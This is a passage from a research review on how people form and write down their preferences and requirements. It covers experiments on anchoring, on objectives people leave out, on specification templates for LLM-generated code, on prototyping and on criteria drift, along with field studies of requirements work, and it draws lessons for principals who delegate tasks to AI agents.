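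Ariely and colleagues looked for this convergence and did not find it. Their 132 listeners priced the noise nine times, hearing it again whenever they accepted a price. Those who had started from 50 cents continued to set higher prices than those who had started from 10 cents. The auction was a harder test because economists expect competition to correct mistakes. In groups of six to eight, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within a group drew closer together over nine rounds, but groups that had started from different numbers stayed apart. The average payment for a noise was 59 cents in the groups that had started from a dollar and 8 cents in those that had started from 10 cents.

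A defender of Plott's hypothesis could fairly object that 25 minutes with a pair of headphones is little practice, and that people have no need to know the price of an unpleasant noise. The interviews about gambles don't settle the question either. Nine of the eleven participants changed an answer after somebody pointed out the inconsistency, but they may have discovered what they really preferred or just changed their answers to satisfy a persistent experimenter.

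Stable preferences after practice are therefore poor evidence that a person had them beforehand. In the experiment with three numbers, 55% of the students first asked about 10 cents said they would hear a noise again for that amount, as did 73% of those first asked about 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. By the third noise, 82% would accept 90 cents and only 41% would accept 10. The students had formed firm prices during the session, and the first number they were asked about had helped to set them. A principal who always gives an agent the same answer may have had that preference for years, or may have formed it by accident at their first meeting.

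Whether people construct their preferences or discover them, the first sentence they type about an unfamiliar question is a poor guide to what they would say later. The two accounts therefore lead to similar advice for a principal deciding whether to skip the specification. They differ on what an agent could infer with enough data, because on Plott's reading there is a definite preference to find.

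### Objectives people leave off the list

The experiments with gambles and noises concern how people value things already in front of them. A requirements document must also list everything that matters, which people are bad at doing. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective relevant to an important decision. The students then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and marked the ones they had already written in some form. The other ticked items were objectives they recognized but had failed to list themselves.

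| | Choosing a business school, full-time students | Choosing a business school, executives | Choosing a summer internship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the participant's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized only from the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each study, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later endorsed. Among the full-time students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one. The executives ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had missed their top objective.

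The students in the internship study were making the decision at the time, and they had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. Even so, they did no better. On a nine-point scale, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to a decoy objective that no student had mentioned, so they weren't simply rating everything as important.

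The design of these experiments can't distinguish the construction view from a transmission view that allows for bad memory. Bond and colleagues treat the problem mainly as one of retrieval, in which people have the objective but fail to bring it to mind. But some students may never have cared about, say, flexibility for personal interests until they saw it on a list, and formed the objective as they ticked the box. Either way, the objective would have been missing from a one-sentence request.

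Bond and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap, which is that they did not test whether fuller lists lead to better decisions. A student who forgot to write "is enjoyable to do" might still have turned down a miserable internship after meeting the people who worked there. An agent that chose the internship from the written list would not have had that chance. Omissions therefore do more harm when a principal delegates the choice, though none of these studies tested delegation.

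### Why a blank page is not enough

If people miss half of their objectives after a week's reflection, a manager starting with an empty document will probably miss many too. Bond, Carlson and Keeney investigated why people miss objectives in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a master list and asked them why they had left some out. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% described thinking too narrowly, by fixing on a few aspects of the decision, and 36% described not thinking hard enough.

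The earlier data supported both explanations. Bond and colleagues sorted each master list into four categories of related objectives. If the 62 full-time students had drawn on all categories evenly, each would have produced about 1.8 objectives in their strongest category and 1.4 in their weakest, but they produced 2.6 and 0.6. They also left out some objectives in their strongest category. People seem to follow one line of thought to several related objectives, then fail to move on to another. Someone at the clinic who starts with revenue will think of visits, cancellations and idle equipment, but may never think of the nurses' shifts.

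To test ways of helping people list more of their objectives, Bond and colleagues asked 295 business students what they wanted from an internship. The students listed 6.4 objectives on average, and each then received one of six prompts to extend the list.

| Prompt | Objectives added, on average | Share of students who added any |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.6 | 20% |
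| The same request, with a warning that people usually miss half | 2.8 | 88% |
| Warning, plus a request for at least three more | 3.1 | 87% |
| Warning, plus a request for at least six more | 3.9 | 94% |
| Warning, plus a request for at least nine more | 4.9 | 87% |
| Warning, plus four categories to consider | 3.6 | 81% |

Inviting students to look over their lists led to almost no additions, because most believed that they had finished. They added more objectives when they were told that they had not. The added objectives were on average as important to them as the original ones, so the students were not padding their lists. Categories added little once students had received this warning. In a study of 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, however, a second attempt arranged by category added an average of 4.5 objectives to the original 7.3. That study had no comparison group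 that made a second attempt without categories, so the categories may not have caused the increase.

Seeing a few examples did not help people list their objectives. In a further study of 158 business students, those who saw four sample objectives before writing their own later recognized 10.8 on average that they had missed, against 7.9 for students who started from blank lines. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. A nearly complete list helps because people need only recognize what applies to them, whereas a few examples can fix their attention on those few. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list first and consult a template afterward. People who start from an agent's suggestions may likewise overlook aims that the agent had no way of knowing.

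The field's standard specification templates, with headings such as performance and safety, work somewhat like the prompts in these experiments. A blank text box resembles the plain request to review the list. It is therefore useful to compare prompted with unprompted principals, as well as writing with not writing. A principal who answers three awkward questions aloud may come up with more requirements than one who drafts alone for an afternoon.

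### Fixing the criteria first

Written criteria can also keep people from adjusting their standards to suit a favorite. Uhlmann and Cohen, in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), ran three studies in which participants judged male and female applicants for jobs stereotypically associated with one sex, such as police chief. The applicants had different strengths, for instance street experience or formal education. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the favored sex happened to have, though they did not attribute different strengths to applicants because of their sex. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

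This is the best experimental support for the yardstick function of a requirement. The benefit came from when the participants stated their criteria. They did not need the criteria to instruct anyone else, and they may not have learned anything about themselves by stating them. At the clinic, a limit of one overfull day in twenty would have restrained both finance and nursing if they had set it before the first month's figures arrived.

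The result may not hold in workplaces, where managers have departments to defend and can always reopen a criterion that has become inconvenient. Other researchers have since treated motivated discrimination as only one of several competing theories of hiring, so the explanation is not settled. Committing to criteria early also locks in mistakes. If people miss half of their objectives on the first attempt, their early criteria will be incomplete, and a rule against changing them would exclude any objective that somebody remembers later. A sensible rule would let people add criteria before they see the results but make them explain any change afterward.

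### When giving reasons does harm

There is good evidence that putting preferences into words can make choices worse. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson and colleagues had students evaluate two kinds of posters, fine art and humorous pictures, and choose one to take home. Some of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

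Wilson and colleagues attributed this to some reasons being easier to put into words than others. People asked for reasons cite features that are easy to name and sound plausible, even if those features had little to do with their original feeling. It is easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with. People then form a new opinion based on the reasons they gave, and choose a poster accordingly. Over the following weeks their original feeling returns, but they still have the poster they chose.

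An earlier experiment with jam had a similar result. Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991) compared students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of trained tasters. Students who had analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who had simply tasted and rated them. A second study found the same effect in students choosing college courses, so the problem is not confined to taste and decoration. Expert opinion is a debatable standard for what a student should enjoy, however, so the poster study, which used the students' own satisfaction, is more persuasive on that point.

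These results are a problem for both views of what drafting does. Someone with a settled want may misstate it, and someone who constructs a want by stating it can construct one that they will not hold a month later. The students' old feelings returned, which fits Plott's picture fairly well because it suggests that they had a preference before anyone asked them to explain it. An agent that had watched which pictures a student lingered over might have chosen a better poster than the student did after writing an essay about it.

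The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because they gave participants different tasks and measured different things. Bond and colleagues asked what people were trying to achieve, while Wilson and colleagues asked why they felt as they did about particular objects. Both used posters, and in Bond and colleagues' exercise only 6% of the students with a usable answer said that they couldn't put their objectives into words. But people can write fluently and still leave out what matters, as Wilson's students presumably did. Bond and colleagues counted objectives, whereas Wilson and colleagues checked whether people were happy with the result once they were home. A principal cares most about being happy with the result, and on that question the evidence of harm is more direct.

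*The Disruptive Effects of Explaining Attitudes* (Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, 1989) found that giving reasons changed the opinions of people who knew little about the subject and had much less effect on those who knew it well. An experienced nurse's account of what goes wrong on a crowded day is probably more reliable than a new manager's explanation of why one booking screen feels better than another.

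These experiments suggest that stating wants helps when what matters can be named and checked, such as a waiting time, a budget or an office that must stay open until six. Stating wants distorts them when they are mostly responses to how something looks, sounds or feels to use. None of the experiments tested this distinction directly. If it holds, a specification for a clinic's website should state how quickly a patient must be able to cancel an appointment, but patients should choose the layout by trying several. Bond and colleagues also recommend trials, including temporary employment and money-back guarantees, because people learn what matters to them by noticing what satisfies them. Brooks said something similar about prototypes, though asking people to justify their reaction to a prototype may distort that reaction.

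### One person and twelve executives

Nearly all of these experiments concern one person making a choice alone, and most participants were students at American universities. Bond and colleagues describe the exception closest to a requirements document, a case from the 1990s. Seagate, a disk drive maker, had bought about a dozen software firms and needed common objectives for the merged company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders and other interests, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

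Bond and colleagues say that the executives later recognized the other objectives as relevant. The evidence for this is weaker than in the student studies, because the executives approved the combined list as a group instead of ticking items privately. A head of sales who raised no objection to "develop product standards" may not have wanted it very much. Some gaps may also reflect a division of labor, since the person responsible for customers has less reason to mention employee benefits. Still, if the executives had each typed a request on the company's behalf from their own lists, 11 of the 12 would have left out most of what the company said it wanted.

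For groups, Bond and colleagues (2010) advise each person to list objectives alone, try to double the list and only then discuss it, because early talk draws everyone toward the ideas they hear first. The auctions give a reason to take this advice seriously, since bidders who watched one another's prices came to agree more closely on a figure that an experimenter had planted. An auction for noises differs greatly from a committee meeting, but it shows that people can converge on a number that has little to do with what they wanted.

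Combining lists also leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is deciding how much of one objective to give up for another. The group's final list includes everyone's objectives, so nobody has to give anything up. Finance and nursing could both sign a list containing "more visits" and "shorter waits" and still disagree about how many minutes of waiting an extra visit is worth. None of these experiments had two people with opposed interests settle such a question together and write down the answer.

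## Experiments in which people specified software before building it

The experiments with gambles, noises and internships ended once people had stated what they wanted. Testing whether a written specification leads to a better result requires building something with and without one, which is expensive. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of such comparisons, found only a few. A convincing comparison needs many teams to build the same thing, and hardly any company would pay to do a real project twice, so researchers choose small problems and usually recruit students.

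### Three amounts of specification

The most direct test was *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), in which 72 people with some training in requirements engineering used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write a Python function. Half wrote a function that suggests meeting times on a day with events already in the calendar, and the other half wrote one that checks whether limited resources can cover a set of requests. Both task descriptions left out rules that a working program would need. The calendar description, for instance, mentioned "typical working hours" without saying what they were.

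Onagh and Nayebi split the participants at random into three groups of 24:

- The group with no template could start prompting straight away.
- The group with a short template first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- The group with a long template first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints, and also functional requirements, invariants, negative requirements, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

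An invariant is a property that must hold every time the program runs, such as "no suggested meeting overlaps an existing event". A negative requirement is something the program must never do, such as suggesting a meeting that ends after the office closes.

Participants wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Each hidden test checked for one kind of mistake.

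| | No template | Short template | Long template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests failed, average out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Share failed: invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Share failed: omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Share failed: unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Share failed: edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Share failed: tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

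The long template cut failures by 47% and the short one by only 9%. Just one of the 72 programs passed every hidden test.

The short template probably did little because people could fill in most of it by rewording the task description, which already gave the goal, inputs and outputs. The description left out what must never happen and which of two equally good answers should come first, so people with the long template had to work that out. People with the short template could have written an invariant under "constraints", but the results suggest that few did. Similarly, when Bond and colleagues simply asked students to review their lists of objectives, the students added almost nothing.

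Kwan and Berry describe an older experiment at British Aerospace that gives similar evidence. Two teams specified the same security gateway, a device that decides whether a message may travel over an insecure line. One team used conventional methods. The other also wrote the security functions in a formal language, in which every statement has an exact mathematical meaning. The formal team sent the customer about 60 questions, against about 40 from the conventional team. Based on the reported shares, roughly 19 of the formal team's questions concerned data and 8 concerned exceptional conditions, against 4 and 3 for the conventional team. The formal work took about 25% more effort. With one team on each side this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a demanding format could help by making it harder for people to hide missing information behind vague wording, so they ask for it.

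### Is the difference real?

The result was statistically significant only before correction for multiple comparisons. Using a model that adjusts for the task, Onagh and Nayebi found that the long-template group had 0.48 times as many failures as the group with no template (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93, p = 0.029). After they applied the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of comparisons in a study, the p-value was 0.205, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

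The unadjusted comparison of the three groups is much stronger, with F(2, 69) = 26.77 and p < 0.001. F is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them, so the published averages are enough to recover the spread within a group:

variance between groups = 24 × (4.01² + 2.14² + 6.15²) / 2 = 702

variance within groups = 702 / 26.77 = 26, which gives a standard deviation of about 5 failures

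The difference is probably real, though it is harder to say what it means. A gap of 10 failures between two groups of 24 people is unlikely to be chance when people within a group typically differ from its average by about 5. The adjusted model was a negative binomial regression, which suits counts with no upper limit, but nobody could fail more than 33 tests. The model's interval is also several times wider than the spread within the groups would imply.

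Onagh and Nayebi based the hidden tests on the task descriptions and on their own choice of "plausible domain rules". If a test assumed that the working day ends at five, a participant who sensibly chose six would fail it. The participants had no meetings of their own to schedule, and nobody asked them what they wanted, so the experiment measures how well they anticipated the researchers' rules. The tests also covered invariants, edge cases, tie-breaking and constraints, all of which were headings on the long template. The finding that people handle edge cases better after a prompt to list them is useful, but participants given a template with different headings might have scored worse on the same tests.

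### The puzzle of the acceptance criteria

Onagh and Nayebi also examined which parts of a specification were associated with passing hidden tests. For each part, they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of passing a hidden test when the specification includes that part divided by the odds when it doesn't. The ratio was 2.80 for functional requirements and 2.62 each for invariants and negative requirements. It was 0.37 for acceptance criteria, meaning the odds of passing were lower when the specification included them.

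Onagh and Nayebi don't believe that they did. They suggest that acceptance criteria turn up more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that specifications with acceptance criteria were usually written on the short template. In the printed templates, only the short one has a heading for acceptance criteria, and only the long one has headings for functional requirements, invariants and negative requirements. The paper's prose describes the long template as adding to the short one, which would have kept the acceptance criteria, but the printed form omits them.

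The averages support this explanation. People with the long template passed 21.62 tests and failed 11.38, for odds of 1.90. People with the short template passed 13.33 and failed 19.67, for odds of 0.68. The ratio of these odds is 2.80, the same figure as for functional requirements, and its inverse is 0.36, almost the figure for acceptance criteria. The analysis repeatedly measured the difference between the two templates, so it cannot show which heading caused that difference. It therefore does not provide evidence against acceptance criteria or show that invariants matter most.

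### One revision later

After the first version, Onagh and Nayebi gave everyone a new requirement, either that Friday meetings start no later than 15:00 or that at least one resource stay unallocated. People who had filled in a template updated it before changing their code.

Only eight of the 72 participants broke something that had previously worked: two with no template, two with the short one and four with the long one. Onagh and Nayebi report that the damage was less severe with the long template. Their averages correspond to two lost tests in total with no template, nine with the short one and four with the long one. Affected programs lost an average of one test each with the long template, the same as with no template, so the difference comes entirely from the two short-template programs.

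Participants had also predicted how well their code would do. Onagh and Nayebi report the average prediction on a five-point scale and the gap between the predicted and actual pass rates, but they do not discuss a more interesting result in these predictions. If the scale divides 0–100% into five equal bands, the average prediction and the gap together give the actual pass rate. This method reproduces the known first-round results to within one percentage point, so it should also work for the second round.

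| | No template | Short template | Long template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted pass rate, first version | 58% | 45% | 43% |
| Actual pass rate, first version | 35% | 40% | 66% |
| Predicted pass rate, after the change | 63% | 56% | 56% |
| Actual pass rate, after the change (estimated) | 40% | 73% | 74% |

After one revision, the people with the short template had almost caught up. The new requirement changed the correct answer to some tests and may have made them easier to pass, but the group with no template had the same tests and gained only about five points. Perhaps having a page to revise gave people the second careful pass that Berry and Wing thought might matter most. If the estimate is right, "lightweight structure barely helped" is true only of a first draft, which matters much more to a principal whose agent acts on that draft than to one who expects to revise.

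The table also casts doubt on the claim that explicit specifications improved people's judgment of their code. People with no template overestimated their first version by 23 percentage points, and people with the long template were off by almost as much in the other direction, underestimating theirs by 22. The short-template group judged its first version most accurately on average, overestimating by about 6 points, though an average can hide large individual errors that cancel out. Writing down everything that could go wrong may simply make people more pessimistic, regardless of the code's quality. For a principal, pessimism is usually the less harmful mistake, since it leads to extra checking, while overconfidence leads them to accept bad work. But a principal who expects 43% and gets 66% may throw away something usable.

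### Telling the model or making the author think

A long template could help by giving the model more information or by making the person filling it in think. Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that they tested the whole activity of specifying, including planning and reflection. They also measured how much of each specification reached the model. People with the long template mentioned 60% of its elements in their prompts, compared with 45% for the short one. Those who reused more of what they had written failed 14.06 tests on average, compared with 19.46 for those who reused less, but after adjustment this difference could easily be due to chance. An experiment that withheld the completed specification from the model would distinguish between the two explanations.

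*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without people. The agents had to rebuild 200 existing programs, using the documentation and a copy of each program that they could run but not look inside. Normally one agent explores the program and writes code as it goes. In *SpecFirst*, a separate agent explores first and writes a specification, which a coding agent then works from. Pass rates rose by between 6.9% and 21.3% across four models. One failure of the usual method suggests that a written specification helps by keeping details available through a long job. The agent found the full index of a program's functions on its fourth turn but never mentioned six groups of them again. It left all six out of its version, which failed 126 tests as a result.

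In these tasks, however, the wanted behavior already existed in a running program, so nobody had to decide what it should be, and the transmission view was correct by design. The gain shows that a specification can help an agent even when no principal learns anything from it. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* adds that on easier tasks, most of the gain credited to specifying first comes from reasoning before coding. A model that already reasons at length would then gain less from a written specification.

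This also limits how far the 47% figure applies today. ChatGPT-4o was well behind the best models by the time Onagh and Nayebi published. A newer model would probably work out on its own that meetings shouldn't overlap, so the long template's advantage might shrink. But no model could infer from the task description that Friday meetings must start by 15:00, because that rule depends entirely on what somebody wants.

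### Specifying against prototyping

All of Onagh and Nayebi's participants then built their software the same way, by prompting a model. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared writing a specification with the alternative Brooks recommended, building a rough version first. Seven student teams built the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams had to deliver a requirements specification in week 3 and a design specification in week 6. The other three had to demonstrate a working prototype in week 5 and wrote neither document. All seven delivered a finished product after ten weeks.

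Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage rated each product from 0 to 10 on four qualities, and they report the averages in *Prototyping and Specifying* (1995).

| | Prototyping teams | Specifying teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Rating for functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Rating for robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |
| Rating for ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
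| Rating for ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Total rating | 18.23 | 18.17 |

The two groups' programs received almost equal total ratings, though the prototyping teams had done about 45% less work. The specifying teams' programs scored higher on functionality and handling of errors, while the prototyping teams' programs scored higher on usability. This makes sense because a team can list functions and error conditions on paper but has trouble judging from that whether a menu will annoy people.

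The specifying teams also built more. When somebody proposed a new feature, a specifying team would say it was "just another sentence in the spec", according to Kwan and Berry, while a prototyping team would add it if there was time. A sentence takes almost no effort to write, so a specification can fill up with features that nobody wants enough to justify the work of building them. People who delegate to agents may find it even harder to resist adding features, since having an agent build them seems to take almost no effort either.

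Seven teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the two groups were not evenly matched. Members of the prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience and 18 months of experience with Pascal, the language they used, while members of the specifying teams averaged 36 and 7. Two of the three prototyping teams had two members, while three of the four specifying teams had three, which would account for some of the difference in hours. The task also suited prototyping, because the cost formulas came from a published book and about 70% of the code went into the user interface. Berry and Wing objected that the specifications may have been informal ones that software tools couldn't check, and that the experiment ended before the prototyping teams had built a second, production version.

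In 1990 two more student teams built the same program in Denmark using a mixture of specifications and prototypes, choosing whichever would reduce the biggest risk at each stage. Mathiassen and colleagues gave these products an average total rating of 28, spread fairly evenly across the four qualities. The Danish students had better computers and a lighter course load, and they helped design the experiment. Two of the three raters had also supervised them. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore avoid comparing the totals and emphasize the even spread, which modestly supports the common-sense advice to use both methods.

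Writing requirements can work like prototyping if someone reacts to each draft. Kwan and Berry describe a project in which Berry was the customer for a drawing program and had the developer, Lihua Ou, write its requirements as a user's manual. She planned to spend two months on the manual but spent nearly five and produced eleven versions, some with extensive changes because she and Berry had misunderstood each other. Building and testing then took about four months instead of the planned six, and she finished on time. This was a favorable case, with one developer and a customer who knew what he wanted because he had already used prototypes by earlier students.

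### What the word "requirement" does to a design

*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) reports two experiments testing Ralph's worry that the word "requirement" keeps people from looking for alternatives. The researchers listed 25 features for a health and fitness app. Some participants received them as "ideas", with wording such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Others received the same features in the same order as "requirements", with "shall" in place of "might". In the second experiment, the requirements were also sorted into five levels of priority. Participants had an hour to sketch an app on paper, and judges who did not know which list each designer had seen scored the sketches from 1 to 5.

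| | First experiment: ideas | First experiment: requirements | Second experiment: ideas | Second experiment: prioritized requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originality | 3.43 | 2.67 | 3.06 | 2.06 |
| Practicality | 2.52 | 3.48 | 1.94 | 3.12 |

The first experiment had 42 participants and the second had 34. All four differences were statistically significant. Changing one word had a large effect in the first experiment. A randomly chosen sketch from the "requirements" group was less original than one from the other group 66% of the time, more original 16% of the time, and equally original the rest of the time.

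Mohanani and colleagues call the cause requirements fixation, meaning that designers lean too heavily on anything labelled a requirement. Their evidence is mixed. Participants who saw the word "requirements" rated the list as more important. But when the researchers controlled for that rating, the correlation between wording and originality barely weakened, from −0.430 to −0.400, while the correlation between wording and practicality weakened much more, from 0.338 to 0.201. They had expected the opposite. The wording clearly affected the designs, but nobody yet knows how.

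The "shall" wording also led to more practical designs, which may matter far more than originality to a clinic that needs a booking system by spring. It does harm when the listed items aren't really requirements. The researchers had copied these 25 features from existing apps, and no user had asked for any of them. Mohanani and colleagues advise keeping the word "requirement" for things that are important and well supported by evidence, and suggest stating how certain each item is. That would be sensible when writing for an agent too, though they tested human designers, mostly postgraduate students, and a language model may not react to "shall" as people do.

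### Criteria that change once results appear

Even someone who specifies software carefully must eventually judge the result, and judging can change their criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine people who built products on language models. Each participant had 100 outputs from a model asked to pick out well-known people, companies and other named things from tweets. Participants used the EvalGen tool to set criteria for a good output, mark examples as good or bad, and generate automatic checks that matched their marks.

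Marking outputs changed participants' criteria, an effect that Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. Participants needed criteria to mark outputs, but they worked out some of those criteria only by marking. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not imagined. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every item on the list to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to most items after seeing how often the model fell short. Another had banned hashtags, then saw an output that changed the tweet's "#Nike" to "Nike". The rule did not clearly cover this case, and the participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

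The study was small and used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now a very old model. Most participants worked on a task that the researchers had supplied and had little reason to hold firm views about it beforehand. Newer work suggests that the effect doesn't depend on weak models. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which tests a tool for scoring records with a language model, one participant already had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for children. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own marking schemes when they applied them to real writing.

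Criteria drift supports the construction view more than it supports drafting. The participants formed or refined their standards while looking at results, and writing the standards down first did not settle them. One person who had started from criteria regretted it and thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first. The participant scoring blood loss may always have known that children are more vulnerable and merely needed a reminder, which would fit the transmission view. That explanation is less plausible for the shift from "all" to "most", where the new standard seems to have come from what the model could do.

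Written criteria should prevent that shift, as they did in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiments. When someone relaxes a rule after seeing the model break it, an observer can't tell whether they have learned that the rule was too strict or are making excuses for the model. Sticking to the old rule can also lead people to record judgments they disagree with. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice marked outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, despite believing the outputs were fine.

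*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) partly corrects for changes in how generously people rate. Participants rated research ideas in two rounds, each of which included some control ideas. If a participant rated the control ideas more generously in the second round, the researchers subtracted that increase from that participant's ratings of the new ideas. This helps distinguish better ideas from more lenient ratings, but it doesn't show whether participants were right to become more lenient.

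### What people can write before they see a result

People can usually write prohibitions and invariants in advance, because this requires knowing the work rather than seeing the product. Clinic staff know without a trial run that one patient cannot have two appointments at the same time, and that a patient who needs an interpreter must not get a slot when no interpreter is on duty. They also know the rules for exceptional days, such as who goes home when the clinic is overfull. But they rarely mention these things unprompted, so the template's headings matter more than its length.

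People are much worse at predicting in writing whether software will be pleasant to use, and at describing kinds of mistakes they haven't yet encountered. The teams in Boehm's experiment that wrote specifications first thought about their users for weeks, yet their programs were harder to use than the other teams' programs. A principal can write "easy to use", but an agent can't check its work against that phrase, and the principal won't know what it means until they try something.

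Limits and tolerances fall in between. The clinic can write "no patient waits longer than 30 minutes" on the first day, but the number is a guess, and the page should label it as one. The clinic can improve the guess and still keep a fixed standard by looking at one set of results, setting the criteria, and then applying them to a different set. The agent could replay last spring's attendance records with 48 bookings a day and show finance and nursing what each day would have looked like. The two departments could argue over those days, agree on a limit, and apply it to the real schedule from the first morning.

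## Field studies and surveys of requirements work in companies

Participants in the software experiments rarely had to agree with anyone whose interests differed from theirs. In companies, the people who sell, use and pay for a product may all have a say in what it should do. Researchers can study how these people reach agreement, but it is harder than in an experiment to tell what caused a good result.

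### Who steered large projects

Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems*, interviewed staff from 17 large projects. Most of the systems were military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more to build, according to Johnson's notes on the study, *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*. Curtis and colleagues examined how three problems affected productivity and quality: few of the staff knew much about the field the software was meant for, requirements conflicted and kept changing, and communication broke down.

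On about a third of the projects, one person, usually a senior engineer, had remarkable control over the direction and outcome. Colleagues sometimes credited this person with saving the system. These engineers stood out because they understood the application much better than their colleagues did. Controlling a design differs somewhat from settling a dispute between two customers, and people may exaggerate a rescue in hindsight. Still, the interviews suggest that large projects with formal customers often depended on one person's judgment of what the system should do.

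An agent that fills in a one-sentence request takes on a similar role. Its broad knowledge might relieve the shortage that Curtis and colleagues found. But designers also needed scenarios of how people would operate the system, and customers didn't share these often enough. Devos, in a reply on Johnson's page, suggested that users may not know the scenarios, or may not want to share them because they have informal workarounds alongside the official procedures. An agent's general knowledge of the field doesn't help much in either case.

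### One-line requests at Unisys

The Australian Center for Unisys Software built products for customers it rarely dealt with directly. Product managers and marketing staff in the United States sent it one-line statements of required features. Developers did not fully understand these statements, designers built what they thought the statements meant, and nobody recorded the reasons for a request. The center was in much the same position as an agent with a short prompt. Its projects always grew well beyond their original scope.

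In August 2001, staff from several of the center's departments began meeting to break each feature into detailed requirements, and they wrote down a reason and a test scenario for each requirement. One feature request consisted of the words "Scriptable Interface". The requirements they wrote for it included a way to move existing screen designs into the new tool, because customers would probably want to keep them. Anyone who wanted to change a requirement later had to describe the change, estimate the work and get approval.

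In *Requirements Engineering and Downstream Software Development* (2005), Damian, Chisan and colleagues followed a project through 18 months of a new requirements process and collected evidence from 31 of its members. Everyone who answered the question said the process had revealed further details and dependencies. Sixty-four percent of respondents reported less rework than on earlier projects, though 30% reported more.

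The most convincing figures concern planning. Team leaders estimated the work for 26 features before the analysis sessions and again afterward, with no development in between. The second estimates were much closer to the work eventually done. The project manager said that better estimates had allowed the center to drop features it lacked the resources to build, which it would have attempted in earlier releases. Negotiations with the product managers in the United States also became shorter, because the Australians could say what each request would involve.

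Even with detailed requirements, people still discovered new ones. Staff filed 77 change requests, 68 of them during design and coding, and about seven people took part in each. The process let them weigh a change before anyone built it.

In *An Empirical Study of the Complex Relationships between Requirements Engineering Processes*, Damian and Chisan (2006) drew on 30 months of observation to explain where the benefits came from. They concluded that an effective requirements process had made the project's other processes work better, which improved negotiation, planning and testing, reduced rework and led to a better product.

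Some of these gains would matter less to a principal who uses an agent. Engineers at the center had often walked to one another's desks to ask what a feature meant, and a single agent that designs, codes and tests has fewer colleagues to consult. The negotiation over which features were worth building would matter just as much, because it concerned what the company wanted. But the 18-month study can't show whether the company got more of what it wanted. The respondents were engineers, documentation writers and managers on the project, and the researchers did not ask customers about the product.

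### What companies say goes wrong

Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) is a series of surveys about problems with requirements in practice. In a paper of the same name, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) report the 2014–2015 round, which 228 companies in ten countries completed. One representative of each company, or of each independent unit of a large one, chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure. The table shows seven of the ten most common choices.

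| Problem | Companies that chose it | Share of those that blamed it for a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 39% |
| Poor communication between project team and customer | 93 (41%) | 48% |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 51% |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 37% |
| Difficulty separating requirements from known solutions | 56 (25%) | 18% |
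| Too little support from the customer | 45 (20%) | 53% |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 34% |

The most frequent complaint is consistent with the laboratory finding that people leave out about half of their objectives. The fifth row gives some support to Ralph's claim that people mistake designs for requirements. Few companies blamed this mistake for a failure, but a team that makes it may never learn that a better design existed.

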